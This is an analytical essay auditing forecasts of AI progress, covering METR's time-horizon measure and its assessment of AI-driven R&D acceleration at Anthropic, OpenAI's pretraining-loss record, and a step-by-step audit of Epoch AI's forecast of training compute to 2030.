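In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus praises the care METR took over its tasks but rejects the premise that the time people take to do a task measures its difficulty. One task, writing software that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours on average. Finding the letters "r" in "strawberry" takes a person seconds, yet it became a standard example of what language models get wrong. Marcus also complains that METR's publicity left out the technical paper's caveats.

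In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to how people use the measure. Many who share the graph suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but the benchmark covers software engineering.

METR accepts much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a job, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *Notes* also report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR defends the trend by arguing that other domains show similar exponential growth from different levels. In its original data, an exponential also fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

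As with the staff surveys, a constant bias in the human times would leave the growth rate unchanged. A bias that grows with task length is more serious, and METR estimated rather than measured most of its times for long tasks. Suppose the times are accurate for short tasks but twice the true values for long ones, and models move from short tasks to long ones within a year. One of the year's 3.3 doublings would then come from the bias, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months instead of 3.6.

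Naam challenges the growth rate. The length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend predicts. The data cover only four months at one company, but they don't depend on METR's tasks.

METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show how much of the faster progress in checkable work carries over to choosing a research direction, where feedback is slow and success is hard to define.

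### Inside Anthropic

Companies release models at irregular intervals and some time after training them, so their internal records should show a change of pace before public releases do. METR examined Anthropic's records for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of evidence, which included scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

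METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is close to METR's overall estimate of 2x (range 1.3x to 3x). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. A forecaster of the whole field should start nearer to 1.4x.

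The old rate is uncertain too. According to Infobae, METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The new slope is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If the normal rate was 18, the acceleration is 1.6x rather than about 1.9x.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in progress, not 80% of all progress. With progress at twice its old pace, AI's contribution equals 0.8 times the old pace, so progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

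The staff's estimates are much higher. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the best internal model think they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and the trials in the last section show why. If the 12x estimate were right and that uplift had caused the whole doubling, the pass-through from uplift to progress would be ln 2 ÷ ln 12, or about 0.28.

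The evidence for acceleration is weaker from public models alone. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi concedes that without those models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. METR's internal data are evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026) replotted the index in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

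These readings lead to different forecasts. Assuming an old slope of 15 points a year, the index would rise 30 points over the next two years if there was only a jump, 49 if the slope also became moderately steeper, and 58 at METR's new rate. The graph also has fewer independent points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models.

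Outsiders can examine the index, but they cannot recalculate the 80%, verify that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, or check the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would help other companies go faster. Until someone else sees the evidence, an auditor should record the doubling as a measured result with a wide range, and the 80% as expert judgement.

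### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A model's ability to predict text can keep improving long after it has solved a benchmark's hardest tasks. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures this ability as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of successive OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely tokens. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which is equivalent to about 2.1 tokens.

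*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain for METR (2026), fits two slopes to the 13 published models and excludes an unreleased internal model. Loss fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A standard scaling law predicts the opposite. Each time compute grows by a given multiple, the loss above some minimum shrinks by a fixed fraction, so steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller falls. Nobody knows the minimum, but allowing for one makes the acceleration larger. If the minimum were 0.5, the loss above it would have fallen by 5.5% a year before the break, when total loss was about 0.9, and by 52% a year after the break, when total loss was about 0.8. The second rate is more than nine times the first.

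The early slope is misleading, though. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5 and the break, about as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The thezvi post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The record therefore looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than two steady rates. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, also scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so OpenAI could already reach that level before the break by using more compute.

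A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code and the model predicts the whole text equally well, loss per token rises 11%, for example from 0.80 to 0.89. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden real progress during the plateau. It could not explain the 2026 fall if the later models share a tokenizer. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would remove the problem.

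OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, although thezvi doubts this. The test set is OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code in the company's style might score better without being better in general. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a single score does not test the curve's shape. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and that curve also falls over time.

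Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress that loss doesn't show. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that capability is improving seven times as fast.

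Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and compute all at once. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting mainly long-term investment in research and compute, and automation only in part, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

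Under that explanation, the plateau and the drop are parts of a single trend. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by about September 2026, or roughly 0.043 a year. That is twice the earlier rate, whereas the recent drop taken alone is seven times the earlier rate. Starting from 0.76, the average rate would give about 0.72 a year later and the recent rate about 0.60. Those forecasts are far enough apart to test against the next few models, provided OpenAI keeps publishing results on the same test.

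### AI-assisted research as an amplifying factor

A fixed-rate forecast assumes that research gets no faster as models improve. If better models help build their successors, the rate rises. Forecasters sometimes allow for this only once AI can do all the research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for leaving out earlier gains, since AI could speed up research substantially well before full automation.

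Suppose a gain of 15 index points takes 12 months, and each such gain makes research 1.5 times as fast. Later gains may need more research, because people find the easiest improvements first. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

| Research needed for each gain, compared with the one before | Months taken by four successive gains |
|---|---|
| the same | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |
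| 1.2x | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| 1.5x | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.8x | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

A fixed-rate forecast is right only in the third row, where the amplifying factor and the diminishing returns happen to cancel out. In the first row, the steps take no more than 36 months in total, however many there are, so the model predicts unlimited progress within three years. That is a reason to limit the amplifying factor, as with the efficiency gains in the electricity forecasts. In the last row, progress slows even though AI makes researchers faster every year, so rising uplift alone doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

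Several bottlenecks could put the actual outcome lower in the table. Faster researchers need chips to run their experiments, and larger models need more training compute and data. METR saw no evidence that any of these, or a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

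Judgement is another possible bottleneck. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If people still have to choose the experiments and check the results, faster coding will give smaller and smaller gains, as in the model of a half-automated job. Models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks suggest this limit still applies, though they are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

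Forecasters may have already underestimated the amplifying factor at least once. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubles by October. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, it would account for a speedup of about 1.8x. At the low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3x, the same share gives 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

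## A complete audit, step by step: training compute to 2030

Training compute suits a complete audit because it is the product of a few inputs, most of which people have tried to measure. The best-known early forecast of training compute failed within about three years because it included a limit but no calculation of when that limit would be reached.

### A trend that ran out of money

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year (OpenAI rounded this to 10x). OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. It cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

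OpenAI's own figures were enough to estimate when growth would reach the limit. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, say $5 million. If a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year, tenfold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow about 7x a year. At that rate, a single run would need the world's whole hardware budget after 6.2 years, in mid-2024. Starting from $1 million delays this by only ten months.

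Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. Lyzhov (2021) checked the trend in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

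*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the line and priced it at Google's cloud rates. On that line, one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Chip supply would become a limit at around the same time. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in the study's chip count would shift that date by only a year.

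Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would slow. If it had continued from the level they gave for the end of 2021, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 that month, used about 5 × 10^26, or 900 times less. They also expected AI research to rely less on scale and more on better algorithms and specialized models, but the compute used in the largest known run still grew about 4.2x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

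### The eight steps

The procedure below would have caught OpenAI's mistake at step 4.

1. Fix the claim, its date and the data then available.
2. Write the forecast quantity as a product of drivers.
3. List the offsetting and amplifying factors, including any that the forecaster set aside.
4. Give each factor a sign, a size and a limit.
5. Trace pass-through along the chain, one link at a time.
6. Compare the forecast with a baseline forecast.
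7. Attribute the error to the starting value, the growth rates, the omitted factors or the links.
8. State what remains untested.

The rest of this section applies these steps to a more careful forecast from August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

### Steps 1 and 2: the claim and its drivers

Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4x a year. Six more years of that growth gives 5 × 10^25 × 4^6, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

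This is a claim about what would be possible. Epoch examined whether physical and technical limits would allow the trend to continue, but not whether anyone would pay for it. If a company could do such a run in 2030 and chose not to, the claim would still be true. The growth rate also implies a size for the largest run in every year before 2030. We can score that path now, but an auditor should keep it separate from the claim about what is possible in 2030.

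Epoch gives the claim no single probability, calling the run "likely" feasible in some places and "very likely" in others. Its 80% range for electricity alone is 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2 × 10^29 on a log scale. If the range is roughly symmetrical on that scale, the odds of feasibility are not much better than even, considering electricity alone. Epoch describes its power estimates as conservative, which may be why its wording is stronger than those odds.

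"Training run" also needs a definition. AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training a single base model further in different ways. Adding up all the compute behind such a family gives a larger record than counting each round of training separately.

The quantity is a product of six terms:

> largest run = world stock of AI chips × one developer's share × share of that used for the run × operations per second per chip × utilization × length of run

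Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40% utilization, 16 million H100s would complete 2 × 10^29 operations in six months.

### Steps 3 and 4: the limits Epoch counted

Epoch estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | 80% range for the largest run (FLOP) | Main assumption |
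|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) on one campus, or 2 to 45 GW across several |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | delays when chips exchange results |

Epoch expected power to be the first limit on training compute and chips the second. Its power estimate is a good example of how to handle offsetting factors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW if nothing else changed, several times what all American data centers used. But Epoch expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about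 6 GW.

The bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch assumed chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The forecast therefore included memory supply, but not the steep price rises of 2026.

The data range is the widest because nobody knows how useful images and video are for training. Text from the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, would support a run of only 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch reached higher figures by adding other media. It deliberately left out synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. If synthetic data works well, the forecast omits an amplifying factor.

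Latency matters because a model learns from its data in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer of the model before the next can start. Larger models have more layers, and chips lose a little time at each one. Developers can process more data per batch, but beyond a certain size this helps little. Even the low end of Epoch's latency range is 15 times the size of the forecast run.

### The factors Epoch set aside

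Money is the most important of these. Epoch put the cost of the chips for a 2 × 10^29 run at about $200 billion. In 2024, it was hard to imagine one company spending that much. For 2026, Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending and Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

The AI companies' own spending has also kept up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. So far, investment has amplified growth in compute.

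Financing may be close to its limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. In August, Epoch judged from Anthropic's finances that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But AI shares fell sharply in November, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed financing among investors' worries.

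We can repeat the test that OpenAI's trend failed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion together in 2026, 1.8 times the $410 billion they spent in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's American GDP, so that growth almost certainly won't continue. But a single $200 billion cluster doesn't require it to. Amazon could pay for one in 2030 without spending more than in 2026, if it put nearly a whole year's budget into it. Financing is therefore likely to slow the growth of total compute before it rules out the largest training run.

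Investor caution and project delays could matter sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, waiting to see how each product sells before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to get from approval to release, which lengthens each step. The 2024 forecast had no term for either effect.

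Epoch discussed politics mainly as an obstacle to new power plants and transmission lines, and did not anticipate voters rejecting the data centers themselves. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers and sided against the data centers in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). We can't tell from the number of measures how many gigawatts they will block. Developers now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so the votes should mostly affect sites due after 2028, which would host the forecast run.

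Since 19 November, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This export rule could hold back Chinese developers considerably, but it hardly affects the world record, because Chinese sites are far below it. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

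### Step 5: from the world's chips to one run

Total compute has grown faster than the forecast needed. Epoch estimated that the world had between 1.5 million and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. Its central projection of 100 million for a single training run implies a world stock of nearly 400 million by 2030, and steady growth toward that figure would have given about 10 million at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports more than 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch first defined the unit at 16-bit precision and now defines it at 8-bit, which may explain part of the difference.

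Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Construction of large sites is also ahead of what the forecast needs. The largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. The fitted trend is 3.3x a year, and simulations with plausible errors in the data gave 2.3x to 5.1x. One site would hold the necessary 16 million by the autumn of 2028 at 3.3x, or by the autumn of 2029 at 2.3x. Epoch expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so growth will appear to stall over the next year whatever the long-run trend is. Power capacity at the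 largest site has doubled every ten months. At that pace, it would grow from 1.1 GW in spring 2026 to 6 GW about two years later.

Later steps in the forecast are weaker. In 2024, Epoch assumed that one developer could hold 33% of the world's AI chips, its estimate of Google's share, and use 80% of them for a single training run, or 26% of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic somewhat more than a million. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but much of it served cloud customers and other products, and their AI labs may have used less than half of it.

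The 80% also looks high. Epoch AI has described AI's power use as split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and takes half or more now, although companies would rather spend the money on training. The table uses OpenAI as an example to show how these links change the number of chips available for one training run at the end of 2025.

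| Link | Implied by the 2024 forecast | Evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 15 to 20 million | 1.5 to 2 |
| One developer's share | 33% | 8% to 11% | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Share used for the largest run | 80% | 33% to 50% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Chips for one run | 2.6 million | 0.6 to 0.85 million | 0.2 to 0.3 |

So OpenAI probably had at most a third of the chips that the forecast implied for a single run, even though the world had more chips than expected. The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch's 80% was for a peak, when a company moves most of its chips to training for a few months, while the evidence is for an average.

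The biggest gap comes after these links. In six months, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, OpenAI's 0.6 to 0.85 million chips could do about 7 × 10^27 to 10^28 operations, or 14 to 21 times as many as Grok 4's training run used. At 16-bit precision, they could do 7 to 11 times as many. Scattered sites and older chips would reduce this somewhat, but OpenAI still seems to have had enough compute for a much larger run than any that outsiders know of.

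There are several plausible reasons why none did. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens has grown much faster than supply, so developers can earn money immediately by using chips to serve customers. Developers also spend heavily on experiments and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw argues, the obstacle was partly technical and no longer exists.

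### Steps 6 and 7: the baseline and the error

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a simple baseline. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5x a year, because the number of chips and the performance per chip have each grown 1.6x a year. A forecaster who expected the largest training run to grow no faster than the largest supercomputer would use that rate. The paper came out eight months after the forecast, so this baseline benefits slightly from hindsight.

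| Date | Forecast path (4x a year) | Baseline (2.5x a year) | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| July 2026 | 7.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26, unless a larger one has become known |

The forecast path was closer on the first two dates and the baseline is closer now, which is not enough to choose between them. By August 2030 the baseline reaches 1.2 × 10^28, a sixteenth of the forecast.

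The record moves in jumps, so any single comparison with the forecast path is misleading. *Slowdown After 2028* puts both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, from February 2025, at about 3 × 10^26, three times the forecast path at that date. A year later, AI Futures Project still guessed, with wide uncertainty, that no run had used substantially more compute than GPT-4.5's. By then the path had reached 4 × 10^26, just above GPT-4.5, so a year without a new record had only used up the lead. Grok 4's estimated compute is 1.7 times GPT-4.5's, which is compatible with that guess if "substantially" means a factor of two or more.

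The forecast path passed Grok 4's training compute around April 2026. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the forecast is now too high by a factor of 2.5, or eight months of growth at 4x a year. One large run would make it too low instead. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough in 2026 for a run of about 4 × 10^27, a size the forecast path doesn't reach until October 2027.

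We can now attribute the error fairly well. The starting value was sound. None of Epoch's four limits appears to have held back the largest training run, since the world has more chips than the forecast implied and large sites are growing fast enough. The largest run fell short because developers have chosen to give it a far smaller share of total compute than Epoch considered feasible. The forecast therefore looks too slow if we check only total compute, and too fast if we check only the largest known run.

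The same slack existed when Epoch wrote. It calculated that the H100s due to ship in 2024 would support a run of 6 × 10^27, about 120 times the largest run at the time. Its central estimate for 2030 is that the available chips would support a run of 9 × 10^29, only 4.5 times the run it forecasts. So the 4x trend can continue only if developers put a much larger fraction of the available chips into one run than they did in 2024, and so far they have shown no sign of doing so.

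### Step 8: what remains untested

The record has to grow 400-fold from Grok 4's level by the end of 2030, or about 4.5x a year. That is within the 4x to 6x range Epoch has measured since 2020, so nothing so far rules the forecast out. But *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. If the record returned to the forecast path and its growth then slowed that much from the end of 2028, it would end 2030 at about a fifth to a quarter of the forecast 2 × 10^29.

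Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still expects the trend to continue. The risks it considers most credible are changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks, and a shift in how companies produce AI, such as automating much of the research. Of these, the 2024 forecast measured only supply bottlenecks. Automated research could speed up the growth of training compute by attracting more investment, or slow it by making very large runs less necessary.

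Nobody has tested the latency limit, because no known run comes near it. Developers do not disclose how much data they have left or how well synthetic data replace it. Training across several distant sites is still uncommon and has not worked at the largest scale. Even if a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run happens, it may not bring the advance Epoch thought possible, one as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The table below collects the factors. "Guess" marks sizes that rest on outsiders' estimates because companies do not publish the figures.

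| Factor | In the 2024 forecast? | Direction for the largest run | Size so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | included | up | 1.5 to 2 times the implied stock | medium |
| Memory supply | included, but not its price | down | higher prices, while chip capacity still grew 2.5x a year | medium |
| Power at one site | included | limit, not yet binding | record doubling every 10 months | medium |
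| Training data | included | limit | unknown (guess) | low |
| Synthetic data | omitted on purpose | up | unknown (guess) | low |
| Latency | included | limit, not yet binding | none | high |
| 8-bit training | included | up | at most 2x (guess) | low |
| Longer runs | included, at 1.2x a year | up | 1.2x to 1.4x a year (guess) | low |
| One developer's share of chips | included, at 33% | down | 8% to 11% for OpenAI (guess) | medium |
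| Share of chips used for training | included, at 80% | down | 33% to 50% on average (guess) | low |
| Unused room for a larger run | omitted from the path | down | 7 to 21 times Grok 4 (guess) | low |
| Investment | set aside | up so far | compute spending up 3x to 4x a year at OpenAI and Anthropic | medium |
| Financing strain | set aside | down | capital spending about to pass cash flow in mid-2026 | medium |
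| Longer lead times | omitted | down | no much larger site until late 2027 | low |
| Local votes | omitted | down | 41 measures, capacity unknown | low |
| Export rules | omitted | almost none | near zero for the record, larger for Chinese developers | medium |
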